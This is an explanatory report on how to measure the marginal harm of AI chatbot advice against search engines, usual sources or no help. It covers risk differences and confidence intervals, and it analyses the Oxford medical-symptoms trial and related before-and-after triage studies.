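# Measuring the Marginal Harm of AI Advice Against Search Engines, Forums and No Help

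## What marginal harm is and why an error rate needs a baseline

AI chatbots now give advice on symptoms, legal disputes, state benefits and money to people who would once have used a search engine, asked on a forum or gone without an answer. Some of the advice is wrong, and some of the people who follow it are harmed. The baseline is what people would have relied on without the AI, whether a search engine, a forum or no help at all. Marginal harm is the harm that occurs when people use AI advice minus the harm that would have occurred under the baseline. It is negative when the AI prevents more harm than it causes.

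An error rate is the share of answers or decisions that don't match a reference answer the researchers fixed beforehand. A chatbot's error rate alone doesn't show whether people are better or worse off for using it, because that depends on how often they would be wrong otherwise. Suppose a chatbot is wrong in 20% of cases and its users always follow its advice. If people who take the same questions to a search engine are wrong in 30% of cases, the chatbot lowers the error rate by 10 percentage points, which means 100 fewer mistakes per thousand people. If the search users are wrong in only 15% of cases, the same chatbot raises the error rate by 5 points, which means 50 more mistakes per thousand.

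### Two possible outcomes for each person

The definition contains a "would have", and nobody can observe that part directly. Picture a woman with a swollen calf who has to decide whether to see a doctor tonight. She has two potential outcomes, the decision she reaches if she asks a chatbot and the decision she reaches if she uses a search engine. Write each as 1 if it is wrong and 0 if it is right. The chatbot's effect on her is then

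Y(AI) − Y(search)

which comes to +1 if the chatbot leads her into a mistake that search would have spared her, −1 if it saves her from one, and 0 if she would have ended up in the same place either way.

For any one user, we can observe the outcome with AI advice or the outcome with the alternative, but not both. Having her try both in turn doesn't solve this, because she brings to the second what she learned from the first. The statistician Jerzy Neyman formalised this reasoning in 1923, according to *Identifiability, exchangeability and confounding revisited*, and medical researchers have long applied it to drugs. *Threshold‐crossing* explains that in a trial of a new drug, a patient's response to the treatment received is a fact, while the response to the other treatment remains counterfactual. *Methods in causal inference. Part 3* calls this difficulty by its usual name, the fundamental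 problem of causal inference, and traces it to the statisticians Paul Holland and Donald Rubin.

A trial can still estimate an average over many people if chance decides who uses what. Suppose a coin toss assigns each of 1,000 people to one of two groups, or arms, with one using the chatbot and the other using search. The toss has nothing to do with age, schooling or symptoms, so the arms should be similar in these respects and in others that nobody thought to measure. *Causal inference based on counterfactuals* calls such groups exchangeable, meaning that the chatbot users would have done about as well as the search users if they had searched instead. The error rate in the search arm can therefore stand in for the rate the chatbot users would have had with search. This substitution is not safe when people choose for themselves, because those who prefer chatbots may be younger or healthier,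 or have easier questions, and any of these differences might explain a lower error rate among them.

The resulting measure is the risk difference, the error rate in the AI arm minus the error rate in the baseline arm:

Risk difference = (wrong in AI arm ÷ people in AI arm) − (wrong in baseline arm ÷ people in baseline arm)

If 100 of 500 people are wrong in the AI arm and 150 of 500 are wrong in the search arm, the marginal harm is 20% − 30% = −10 percentage points. A negative value means people made fewer errors with the AI. *The role of causal inference in health services research II* defines an average causal effect on hospital readmissions the same way, as one probability minus another.

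The average does not show who gained and who lost. If 30% of people make a mistake when they search and 20% do when they use the chatbot, the risk difference is −10 points. The chatbot could have prevented mistakes for 10% of people and misled nobody, or prevented them for 30% and misled another 20% who would have been right by searching. A trial that sees each person once cannot distinguish these cases, so a chatbot that lowers errors overall may still have caused a particular person's mistake.

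Chance also leaves its mark on any single trial. Random assignment makes the arms alike on average over many trials, but in this one a few more careful readers may have landed in one arm than in the other. A confidence interval expresses how far such luck could have moved the result. For two error rates p₁ and p₀, in arms of n₁ and n₀ people, a common approximation to the 95% interval is

(p₁ − p₀) ± 1.96 × √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₀(1 − p₀)/n₀]

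In the example, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 15 to about 5 points fewer errors. The data are reasonably compatible with true differences inside that range, but not with those outside it. If researchers repeated the trial many times, about 95 in 100 of the intervals they calculated would contain the true difference.

With only 50 people in each arm, the same two percentages give an interval from 27 points fewer errors to 7 points more, so the trial would not show whether the chatbot helps or hurts. Small harms are hard to detect even in sizeable trials. If search users are wrong in 15% of cases and chatbot users in 20%, 500 people per arm give an interval from 0.3 to 9.7 points more errors, which barely excludes zero. In *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) describe two tests a developer could apply when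 there is a limit on added risk. The milder test requires the average increase to be below the limit, and the stricter one requires the upper end of the interval to be below it. If the interval overlaps the limit, they call for a larger sample.

The difference should be reported in percentage points, since ratios can mislead. An error rate of 20% is a third higher than one of 15%, and 0.4% is a third higher than 0.3%, but the first difference means 50 extra mistakes per thousand people and the second means one. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) makes the same point with causes of death: a 5% rise in fatal heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in fatal shark attacks.

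### What the AI is compared with

Studies of AI advice use five main baselines, and each suits a different question.

| Baseline | What people do without the AI | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine | Look the matter up on the web | Is a chatbot better or worse than the tool it most directly replaces? |
| Forum | Read or request replies from strangers | Is AI advice better or worse than advice from other members of the public? |
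| Usual sources | Turn to whatever they would normally use at home | What changes if a person uses a chatbot in place of ordinary habits? |
| Present behaviour | Carry on as they are | Would people be better off doing what the AI recommends than what they do now? |
| No help | Rely on what they already know | Does AI advice improve on a person's own judgement? |

The same chatbot can look good against one baseline and bad against another. Someone who knows nothing about tenancy law may do much better with a chatbot than with no help, but worse than with ten minutes on a housing charity's website. No help is therefore often the easiest of the five baselines to beat, but it is the right one for people who would have asked nobody. The usual-sources baseline comes closest to the definition of marginal harm, but it is somewhat vague because it mixes people who search, phone a relative or guess.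 Researchers normally measure present behaviour through surveys or records, so comparisons with that baseline lack the protection against bias that random assignment gives.

Two neighbouring fields use similar comparisons. *MARIA* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025), which presents a method for organisations that want to replace an existing process with an AI system, argues that the new system should be compared with that process rather than an ideal one. In research on dangerous capabilities, the standard design is the uplift study. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines this as a comparison of how people perform a task with an AI model and with a relevant baseline, such as the internet without AI. A trial comparing AI health advice with web search has the same structure, except that the participants are trying to look after themselves and the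 researchers are looking for errors as well as gains.

### Answers, decisions and outcomes

A study can score the AI's answer, the decision a user makes after reading it, or what later happens to that user. The example of the 20% chatbot assumed that the first two were the same, but in practice they differ. A user may leave out the symptom that matters, misread a correct answer, or pick the wrong suggestion from a list of three, but may also notice that an answer is absurd and ignore it. Bengio and colleagues describe a similar "evaluation gap", in which results on benchmarks, the standard tests developers run on models, do not reliably predict how useful or risky a model will be in the world.

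Chatbot answers are easy to score, and many audits score only those, with no baseline. A baseline for answers is hard to find because a traditional search engine returns a page of links and leaves the user to form an answer. Mitra, Cramer and Gurevich (2024), in *Sociotechnical Implications of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Information Access*, point out that when a language model stands between the user and the web pages, the work of judging whether those pages are relevant and trustworthy shifts from the user to the model. Comparing a chatbot's answer with the top search result therefore leaves out the search user's work of judging the pages and forming an answer. The user's decision, such as "call an ambulance" or "wait until Monday", is the earliest point at which the chatbot and search arms produce the same kind of output, and researchers can score both against the same reference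 answer.

Harm refers to outcomes, which are the hardest of the three to measure. A wrong decision about a swollen calf may lead to a blood clot in the lung or to nothing. Outcomes can take months to appear, and they depend on much besides the advice. Chen and colleagues list delayed or unknowable outcomes and high costs among the reasons evaluators often lack a correct answer to score against. Most trials therefore measure decisions, often about invented cases. To estimate harm, researchers must then take the difference in wrong decisions and weight each mistake by how serious it is.

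### Where the idea of marginal risk came from

The term "marginal risk" entered AI policy through a debate in early 2024 among researchers and governments over whether companies should publish the weights of their foundation models (the numbers that make up a trained general-purpose model), so that anyone could download and alter the models. Critics warned that these open models could explain how to make a pathogen. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, replied that much of this information was already on the internet, and that the relevant quantity was marginal risk, the risk that open models add beyond closed models or older technologies such as web search.

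Kapoor and colleagues proposed six steps for assessing the marginal risk of open models. The analyst first identifies the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources, then establishes how much of that risk already exists without open models, and then what defences society already has against it. The fourth step is to look for evidence of marginal risk, which can now be measured against that baseline. The analyst then considers how easily new defences could meet the added risk, and finally sets out the uncertainties and assumptions behind the analysis. When Kapoor and colleagues applied these steps to seven earlier studies of misuse, they found the analysis incomplete in six. In two cases they worked through themselves, they found that open models added little to the risk from automated searches for software flaws, since attackers had had such tools for years, but added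 considerably to the risk from fake sexual images of real people, which had become much easier for non-experts to make.

The idea is older than AI. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI in London, mentions its use in nuclear energy and transport, where a European principle requires a new system to be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art.

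Kapoor and colleagues were considering deliberate misuse, whereas bad advice does harm by accident. The second, third and fourth steps of their framework still apply almost unchanged. Here they involve asking how often people already get a question wrong, who tends to catch the mistake (perhaps a pharmacist or a relative), and how many errors the AI adds or removes. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework cannot weigh the benefits of a release against its risks. That limitation is less of a problem here, because a risk difference includes the errors that AI prevents as well as those it causes. It still omits other benefits, such as speed or low cost.

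### The ratchet objection

A marginal risk test can let errors accumulate if the baseline moves with each release. Suppose that search users are wrong in 15% of cases and that a regulator tolerates an increase of up to 3 percentage points. A first chatbot with an error rate of 17% passes. If the regulator then compares a second chatbot with the first instead of with search, an error rate of 19% also passes. After five such releases, the error rate is 25%, which is 10 points above search, even though each release added only 2.

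*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* describes two baselines that developers of large models can use. A pre-AI baseline is a world without modern AI systems, for example one with only the technology of 2023, and a post-AI baseline includes the riskiest models already available. Against a post-AI baseline, every new model can look safe while the cumulative risk becomes unacceptable. The paper found that developers were inconsistent about which baseline they were using, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) still reports a variety of baselines across the industry. Williams and colleagues add that companies sometimes argue that weaker safeguards do no further damage once a competitor's model is just as risky, but harm from bad health advice is likely to grow with the number of people exposed to it. An error rate 5 percentage points above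 the baseline means 50,000 additional mistakes if a million people each ask one question, and 500,000 if ten million do.

The usual reply is to fix the baseline at a particular date. In the example, the third chatbot would be at 21%, 6 points above search, and would fail. *Implementing Frontier AI Frameworks*, a 2025 report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, notes that Anthropic used a fixed 2023 baseline for its initial risk assessments. Anthropic kept the option of reconsidering its safeguards if a competitor went ahead without equivalent ones. The report also says that a fixed standard could hold back a careful company while others proceed with weaker safeguards, and that it doesn't account for changes in the world unrelated to AI.

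The first drawback may matter more to a company, but the second is the problem for a study of advice. A fixed baseline stops the ratchet, and search as it was in 2023 would be a good one, but a researcher in 2026 cannot easily give participants that search engine because AI summaries now appear among the results. Baselines defined by people's usual sources or present behaviour also change over time. As more people routinely ask chatbots, a trial that tells its baseline group to do whatever they normally do will increasingly compare AI with AI, unless the researchers forbid chatbots. Such a trial could find a difference near zero even if both groups did worse than people did before chatbots existed.

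## The Oxford trial: chatbots against people's usual sources for medical symptoms

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) compared three chatbots with the sources people normally use when they have symptoms. People using the chatbots chose the right level of care about as often as people using their usual sources, and were worse at working out what might be wrong. But when the researchers gave the same cases directly to the chatbots, the chatbots named a correct condition about 95% of the time. The trial took place in late 2024, and *Nature Medicine* published it in February 2026.

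### Participants, cases and reference answers

The team recruited 1,298 people online, selecting them to match the make-up of the UK's adult population (Bean, Rocher and colleagues, 2026, *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice*, Oxford Internet Institute press release). They randomly assigned each person to one of four arms. Three arms used a chatbot, either OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 or Cohere's Command R+. According to VentureBeat's *Just add humans*, the researchers picked GPT-4o because it was popular, Llama 3 because its weights are open, and Command R+ because it can search the web for material to use in its answers. People in these arms had to consult the chatbot at least once and could keep using it for as long as they liked.

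The fourth arm, the control group, could use any method they would normally use at home. Reuters' *Oxford study shows AI no better than other methods* (2026) mentions internet searches, people's own experience and the National Health Service website. Most of the control group typed the symptoms into Google or another search engine, according to Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots*.

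Participants in the trial worked from vignettes, short written cases that they were to treat as if they had come up at home, rather than asking about their own health. The researchers and a group of doctors wrote ten vignettes, on conditions ranging from a common cold to life-threatening bleeding on the brain. In one, a 20-year-old engineering student gets a crippling headache on a night out with friends. The case includes an important symptom, pain when he looks down, as well as distracting details about his regular drinking, the six people he shares a flat with and the stressful exams he has just finished.

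Press accounts differ on how many vignettes each person saw. The number is one in heise's *ChatGPT as a doctor replacement?* and ten in the publisher's press release, carried in Scimex's *Medical decision-making not improved by AI chatbots*. The trial produced 1,800 chats, so if the four arms were about the same size, each chatbot user had roughly two chats.

Participants answered two questions about each case. They named conditions that might explain the symptoms, then made a triage decision about where the person should seek help, with options ranging from self-care through a GP or urgent care to an ambulance. Doctors had unanimously agreed on the reference answers beforehand. For the student, these were a subarachnoid haemorrhage, which is a bleed around the brain, and an immediate trip to the emergency department. Naming one relevant condition counted as correct, so the scoring was fairly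 lenient and favoured people who listed several possibilities.

### The results

The researchers also gave each model the full vignettes without a participant. *AI's medical skills are stuck behind a human bottleneck* (The Decoder) lists each model's scores, and heise reports the control group's figures.

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 94.7% | 64.7% |
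| Llama 3 alone | 99.2% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ alone | 90.8% | 55.5% |
| Average of the three models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using a chatbot | at most 34.5% | at most 44.2% |
| People using their usual sources | 47.0% | about 43% |

People in all four arms chose the right level of care about 43% of the time, so the risk difference is close to zero. This doesn't rule out harm on this measure. With about 975 chatbot users and 325 controls, each counted once, the formula from the previous section gives a margin of about 6 percentage points either way, so the chatbots could have caused 60 extra wrong decisions per thousand people without the trial detecting them.

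The chatbot users were clearly worse at naming conditions. They succeeded about 34% of the time on average, according to The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026), a reprint of a *New York Times* report. Their error rate was about 66%, against 53% in the control arm, a risk difference of 13 points. The same rough calculation gives a 95% interval of 7 to 19 points. Adam Mahdi, the senior author, told Science News that the gap was statistically meaningful.

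This result often appears as an odds ratio, which is easy to misread. Odds are successes divided by failures, so the control group's odds were 47 to 53, or 0.89, and the chatbot users' odds were about 34 to 66, or 0.52. Their ratio is about 1.7. DHInsights' *Are AI chatbots worth it when patients aren't getting the right answers?* (2026) quotes the published figure, 1.76. VentureBeat reported this as the control group being "76% more likely" to identify a condition, but 47% is only about 38% higher than 34%.

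DHInsights makes a different mistake by describing both outcomes as statistically no different from the control group's, in the sentence just before it gives the 1.76 figure. The trial's own publicity is also inconsistent. The press release says the chatbot users made no better decisions than the controls, which is correct for the level of care but understates their disadvantage in identifying conditions. The project's web page says people are "better off" with online searches or their own judgement, which the evidence supports for conditions but not for the level of care.

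The level of care people chose is the more important outcome for estimating harm. If someone mistakes a brain haemorrhage for meningitis but still calls an ambulance, the error probably does little harm. On this outcome, the trial found little sign that these chatbots added to the harm people's usual sources would have done. However, people in every arm chose badly. Payne, Bean and colleagues (2026) note in *AI in primary care* that both the chatbot users and the controls tended to underestimate how serious the cases were, and that AI did not reliably correct this.

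In one contrary result, the controls were more likely to name a serious condition that the doctors had marked as a red flag, with odds 1.52 times those of the chatbot users. The trial found no corresponding difference in how often people chose the right level of care. But that measure counts staying at home with a haemorrhage and seeing a GP about a cold as one error each, so two groups with the same share of wrong choices can differ in how dangerous those choices are.

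### Where the knowledge was lost

Given the full vignette, the models named a relevant condition 95% of the time. In chats with participants, they did so 65 to 73% of the time, depending on the model, according to heise. Participants named one in their final answers at most 34.5% of the time. The rate therefore fell by 20 to 30 points between the full vignette and the chats, and by another 30 to 40 between the chats and the final answers.

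Ute Schmid, a professor at the University of Bamberg, told heise that she found the comparison with the models "alone" somewhat misleading, because people with expertise and experience of language models had probably written those queries. Her criticism is fair, because the 95% reflects what a model can do with a complete and well-organised case, and hardly anyone describes their own symptoms that way. The figure is best read as an upper limit, and the baseline for marginal harm is still the control arm's 47%.

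Part of the first loss occurred because participants left out information. One participant with the gallstones vignette told Command R+ about severe stomach pains that lasted up to an hour, sometimes caused vomiting and seemed to follow a takeaway, but didn't say where the pain was or how often it came. Command R+ suggested indigestion, and the participant gave that as the answer. According to The Star, about half of the mistakes seemed to occur because users typed too little or left out the most relevant symptoms. Reuters reports that the team studied only about 30 chats in detail, so that share is approximate.

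Much of a diagnosis comes from asking the patient questions. Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late*, cite a 1975 study of 80 new outpatients in which the diagnosis doctors made after reading the referral letter and interviewing the patient matched the final one in 66 cases. The chatbots in the Oxford trial seldom conducted such an interview. Amelung, Bean and colleagues (2026), in *How sensitive do we want AI to be?*, had two experts rate 12 of the 1,800 chats on a scale designed to assess medical school applicants. The models were polite, but they rarely asked targeted questions and left users to work out which information mattered. In one chat about stomach pain, the model began well by asking about food and stress, then settled on overeating after a single reply. A doctor would also have asked where it hurt. The 12 chats aren't typical,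 because Amelung and colleagues chose the longest ones from two vignettes, but those were also the chats with the most room for questions.

Bean told The Star that users shouldn't have to craft the perfect question and that chatbots should ask follow-up questions as doctors do. People may also be less forthcoming with a machine. In an experiment described in the University of Würzburg's *Medical Information Provided to AI Is Often Incomplete* (2026), 500 people wrote symptom reports that they believed either a chatbot or a doctor would read. The reports for the chatbot averaged about 229 characters, compared with 256 for the doctor, and were less useful for judging urgency.

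The chatbots' replies were also inconsistent. The Star quoted Bean as saying that "very, very small words make very big differences". For example, two participants with the same vignette about the student with the headache both told GPT-4o about a stiff neck and pain from light. One described the headache as terrible, and GPT-4o suggested a migraine or tension headache and rest in a dark room. The other described it as the worst headache ever and said it had come on suddenly, and GPT-4o told that person to go to the emergency room.

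The two participants' messages differed in more than wording, because the first left out the sudden onset, a classic warning sign of this kind of bleed. But a stiff neck and pain from light are worrying with any bad headache, and GPT-4o didn't treat them as worrying or ask how the pain had started. Other chats went wrong less because of the user and more because the model gave false information or focused on an irrelevant detail.

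The larger loss came after the chatbot had given a correct answer. The models suggested 2.21 conditions per case on average, DHInsights reports, and only 34% of these were correct. Participants listed 1.33 conditions in their final answers and did about as well as if they had picked one of the chatbot's suggestions at random. They seem to have had little ability to tell the good suggestions from the bad ones. Rebecca Payne, a GP and the trial's clinical lead, writes in Gavi's *Why AI health chatbots won't make you better at diagnosing yourself* that participants did not always notice or remember the relevant diagnosis when they summed up.

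In this trial, people more often failed to use a right answer from the chatbot than accepted a wrong one they could have recognised as wrong. Concern about AI advice usually centres on the second problem, called over-reliance.

The models were less accurate at triage than at naming conditions. On their own, they chose the right level of care in only 56.3% of cases. A person who pasted in the whole vignette and followed the reply would have done about 13 percentage points better than the control arm on triage, compared with 48 points better on naming conditions. Danielle Bitterman of Mass General Brigham, a Boston hospital group, suggested to The Star that models learn mainly from textbooks and case reports and get much less exposure to the kind of judgement doctors acquire through experience.

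### Why exam questions and simulated patients didn't predict this

Developers often report how models score on MedQA, a set of multiple-choice questions from medical licensing exams. The Oxford team compared MedQA scores with the participants' results, and the models' exam scores were higher in 26 of 30 comparisons. In some comparisons, the exam score was above 80% and the participants' success rate was below 20%, according to heise.

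The writer of an exam question has already done the hardest part of a consultation by choosing the facts that matter, putting them in medical language and narrowing the possible answers to a handful. The test ends when the model picks one. None of the losses in the Oxford trial could appear in such a test, because nobody has to describe the symptoms to the model or decide what to do with its answer.

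Simulated patients looked more promising because they hold a conversation. The researchers gave each vignette to a second language model and told it to play the patient. Its instructions were to describe the case in everyday language, keep its messages short, and avoid using medical knowledge or inventing symptoms. The simulated patients consulted the same chatbots and wrote down their conclusions. They named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, VentureBeat reports.

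Real users of the chatbots had a success rate 13 points lower than the control arm, who used their usual sources and succeeded 47% of the time. If the researchers had relied on simulated patients, they would have reached the opposite conclusion about marginal harm, because the success rate with simulated patients was 60.7%, almost 14 points higher than the control arm's.

A likely reason is that a language model playing a layperson still reads and writes like a language model. It can take in the whole vignette at once, is unlikely to leave out the headache's sudden start, and may well recognise the right condition when the chatbot mentions it among several others. The instruction to ignore medical knowledge is hard to enforce. Correcting the simulated scores downwards wouldn't solve the problem, because Bean and colleagues found that neither results on exam questions nor results with simulated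 patients predicted when a model would fail with real users.

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compares 451 people with 31 simulated users on 165 customer-service tasks. The simulated users gave consistently more positive feedback than the people did, and more capable models did not necessarily simulate users more realistically. In *AI medical chatbots* (2026), *BMJ* columnist Helen Salisbury likens the problem to drugs that work in a test tube but not in patients.

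### Were the chatbots worse than search?

The control group could use any source they liked, so the baseline was people's usual sources rather than search alone. Most of them did search, but some relied on what they already knew or went straight to the NHS website. Even so, the press release called chatbots "less helpful than search engines", and Science News put a similar claim under its headline.

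Science News gives a separate figure for people who used search engines, who named a relevant condition more than 40% of the time, compared with about 35% for chatbot users. But this comparison isn't randomized, because people in the control arm chose for themselves whether to use a search engine. Free choice also gave the control arm an advantage, since its members could pick a tool they knew well while the others had to use the chatbot they were assigned. That advantage is realistic for judging whether a health service should steer everyone towards a chatbot, but less so for people who already prefer chatbots and know how to use them.

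The chatbots in the trial were also rather bare. Participants reached the models through a programming interface, The Decoder points out, without the system instructions that companies add to their consumer products, and none of the three was a reasoning model, which works through a problem before answering. Some of the chats that Amelung and colleagues reproduce are plainly defective. One user asked twice whether they needed to be seen that day, and the model replied each time that it could find no information about this. Another received an empty message. The two experts at first disagreed about whether a missing reply was a technical fault or bad behaviour by the model. Such faults count against the chatbots in the trial, but they are weak evidence about ChatGPT as people use it at home.

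The most common objection to the trial is that its models are out of date. OpenAI told The Star that it had retired the model used in the trial and that its current models were significantly better on health questions and about six times more likely to ask a follow-up question. Mahdi, one of the trial's authors, told Science News that the models already had so much medical knowledge that it would be difficult to improve, and that the problem was their interaction with people. Payne, another author, wrote for Gavi that studies of triage with newer models suggest the same problems remain.

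Mahdi's reply holds for naming conditions, where the models alone were close to perfect, but not for choosing the level of care, where they were wrong 44% of the time and had much room to improve. Developers can also improve how models interact with users, as OpenAI's figure for follow-up questions suggests.

Payne's reply has some support. In January 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for medical questions. Lin, in *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short*, describes a test in which it rated 52% of true emergencies as less urgent than doctors did, and 65% of non-urgent cases as more urgent. But *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) argues, based on a partial repeat of that test on several recent models, that the way researchers present a case can change such figures. Even when researchers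 entered identical cases several times, in an experiment described in HealthCapital's *Too Cautious for the Healthcare System*, GPT-5 gave both right and wrong advice on 42% of them.

Hua and colleagues tested the start of the conversation, where the Oxford chatbots had done badly. In July 2026 they sent recent models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic vague first messages, such as one about a sore leg that might be a pulled muscle. In 8 of 12 cases the first reply asked at least three questions relevant to urgency, a clear improvement on the 2024 chats. But 9 of the 12 replies also gave self-care advice before the patient had answered anything. A patient with a sore leg who stopped reading there might never mention the long journey and swollen calf that point to a blood clot. When the models were given a short instruction to ask first and advise later, none of the 12 replies gave early advice.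 The experiment used only four vignettes and ran each once per model, so it shows that this problem can occur but not how often.

None of these tests had both human users and a control arm. They show that newer models still have some of the weaknesses that hurt the Oxford participants, but not whether people who now use these models do worse than people who use their usual sources. Finding that out requires repeating the randomised comparison. The Oxford team plans a similar study in other countries and languages and over time, according to Reuters.

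The trial also used made-up cases. Ethan Goh, who leads a research network on AI and science evaluation at Stanford University, told The Star that people might talk to a chatbot differently about their own health. Someone in pain can say exactly where it hurts, can answer questions that no vignette covers, and has far more reason to read the reply carefully. But the user-experience specialist Nathalie Volkheimer told VentureBeat that a person in blinding pain isn't going to write a very good prompt. Incomplete descriptions are probably not just a product of role-playing. The Würzburg experiment offers a little evidence for this, because reports to a supposed chatbot were also poorer among participants who had the symptoms at the time.

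Both arms used vignettes, so the vignettes bias the comparison only if they handicapped one arm more than the other. They may have handicapped the chatbot users more, because a person who searches can check the written symptoms against a web page one by one, while a chatbot user has to describe the case in their own words. With a real illness there is no written case to check, so some of the searchers' advantage might disappear. The averages also depend on the choice of cases. If each vignette went to about the same number of people, a brain haemorrhage counted as much as a common cold, which is very different from the mix of symptoms that people ask about at home.

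## Trials that test people before and after they get help

In a before-and-after trial, each participant reads a vignette and answers questions from their own knowledge, then uses a tool and answers the same questions again. The first answers provide a no-help baseline to compare with the same person's answers after using the tool. In the Oxford trial, Bean and colleagues recorded only the decisions people made after getting help, so they couldn't measure how the same people would have done without it.

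Comparing people with themselves makes the result more precise. Some people know far more about medicine than others, and when two separate groups answer, that variation adds noise to the comparison. In a before-and-after trial, only the people who switch between a right and a wrong answer affect the result. If b is the share who move from wrong to right, c the share who move from right to wrong, and n the number of people, accuracy changes by b − c, and the 95% confidence interval is roughly

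(b − c) ± 1.96 × √[(b + c − (b − c)²)/n]

### Search engines against no help

Levine and Mehrotra (2021) used this design in *Assessment of Diagnosis and Triage in Validated Case Vignettes Among Nonphysicians* to test whether searching the web helps. In April 2019, they gave each of 5,000 US adults one of 48 short vignettes and asked them to imagine it happening to a close family member. Participants listed the three most likely diagnoses and chose one of four levels of care, from letting the problem get better on its own to calling an ambulance. They then searched the web however they liked, for 12 minutes on average, and answered again.

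The share of people who listed the right diagnosis rose 4.2 points, from 49.8% to 54.0%, as 9.6% of participants moved from wrong to right and 5.4% from right to wrong. The formula gives a confidence interval of 3.1 to 5.3 points, the same as the published one. Using two separate groups of 5,000 people would have doubled the number of participants and still given a wider interval, about 2.2 to 6.2 points.

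Triage accuracy hardly changed. Participants were right in 74.5% of cases before searching and 74.1% afterwards, and the interval for the change ran from 1.4 points worse to 0.6 points better. About as many people switched to a wrong decision as to a right one. The scoring was lenient because Levine and Mehrotra merged the four levels of care into two, so someone who planned to see a doctor within a day about a heart attack counted as right.

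After searching, 85% of people kept their first diagnosis and 87% kept their first triage decision. Levine and Mehrotra suggest that people anchored on their first answer and may have searched for material to justify it. They also argue that the order of the tasks resembles ordinary life, where people form an idea and then look it up. But having to write down an answer first may strengthen the anchoring, so people who search before forming an opinion could benefit more than these participants did.

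By contrast, answering a second time could account for some of the 4.2-point gain. People get more time to think and another look at the vignette, and being asked again may suggest to them that their first answer was wrong. A group that answered twice without any tool would have shown how much of the gain came from this rather than from what people read online, but Levine and Mehrotra didn't include one.

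Medical students gained more from searching. In 2022, Yanagita, Ishizuka and colleagues gave ten vignettes to 48 fifth-year students at Chiba University Hospital in Japan, as reported in *Relationship between diagnostic accuracy and self-confidence among medical students* (2025). The students' accuracy rose from 63.6% unaided to 76.2% with Google. They corrected 72 of their 171 wrong answers (42%) and abandoned 13 of their 299 right ones (4%). The lay people in the American study corrected about 19% of their wrong diagnoses and abandoned about 11% of their right ones.

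Medical training is a likely reason for the gap, since the students knew which symptoms to search for and could judge the pages they found. The vignettes also made searching easy, because they described common diseases in medical language and Yanagita and colleagues kept only cases that all seven doctors in a pilot had diagnosed correctly. The 12.6-point gain is therefore a poor estimate of how much search helps the public. This trial also had no group that answered twice without help.

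The students' confidence rose from 4.9 to 5.9 on a seven-point scale after the search. They became more confident in 75 of the 99 answers that were wrong both before and after it. An accuracy score doesn't capture this change, but someone who is surer of a wrong diagnosis may be slower to get a second opinion. The American participants' confidence, by contrast, stayed the same on average.

### Comparing two improvements

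A before-and-after trial of a chatbot alone compares it with no help. To compare it with search as well, researchers can randomly assign people to use one tool or the other for their second answer. Suppose the error rates come out like this:

| Arm | Wrong before help | Wrong after help | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 50% | 40% | −10 points |
| Search engine | 48% | 43% | −5 points |

The chatbot's marginal effect against search is the difference between the two changes, −10 − (−5) = −5 percentage points. Comparing only the second answers would give −3 points, because the chatbot users happened to start 2 points behind. Both calculations give the right answer on average, but using the first answers lets researchers correct for chance differences between the groups at the start.

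The second arm also controls for extra thinking time, as long as that time helps both groups equally. If a second look at the vignette accounts for 3 points of each improvement, the chatbot contributes 7 points and search 2, and the difference is still 5. The control fails if one tool makes people spend longer on the case or read it more closely.

Anchoring doesn't cancel out in this way. If it makes half the people who would otherwise have changed their answers stick with their first one, the improvements shrink to 5 and 2.5 points, and the difference between them to 2.5. Before-and-after trials may therefore understate how much two tools differ, so a difference near zero is weaker evidence that the tools are equally good than it first appears.

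### A symptom checker and a chatbot

*Technology-supported self-triage decision making* (Kopka, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports a two-arm trial run in Germany in March 2024. One arm saw advice from ChatGPT and the other saw advice from Ada, a symptom-checking app that asks questions and then suggests possible causes and how urgently to seek care. Neither arm used a search engine, so the trial compares each tool only with no help and with the other tool.

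The 600 participants each judged one of 27 vignettes, which came from real people who had described their symptoms while deciding whether to seek care. They chose between emergency care, seeing a doctor and self-care. The researchers had entered the cases into the tools beforehand and showed participants the resulting screens, so nobody could get bad advice by leaving out a symptom, as many people did in Oxford.

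| Correct triage decisions | Ada, before → after | ChatGPT, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Emergencies | 63.6% → 81.8% | 68.2% → 90.9% |
| Cases for a doctor, not urgent enough for emergency care | 82.8% → 83.4% | 83.8% → 85.7% |
| Self-care cases | 13.1% → 36.9% | 16.3% → 8.1% |
| All cases | 53.2% → 64.5% | 54.8% → 54.2% |

Ada raised accuracy by 11.3 points and ChatGPT left it almost unchanged, a difference of about 12 points. Because only 80 people in the Ada arm and 50 in the ChatGPT arm changed their decision, the 95% interval for the difference between the tools can be no wider than about 5 to 19 points. The same calculation for ChatGPT against no help gives a range from about 5 points worse to 4 points better. The trial found no sign that ChatGPT improved triage overall, but a small benefit or a small harm remains possible.

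The total for ChatGPT stayed flat because gains on some cases nearly offset losses on others. Calculating back from the percentages gives 22 participants with an emergency and just over 120 with a self-care case in each arm. After reading ChatGPT's advice, 8 more people were right about cases that needed a doctor or an ambulance, and 10 fewer were right about cases they could have handled at home. In the Ada arm, 29 of the 34 additional correct decisions were about self-care cases.

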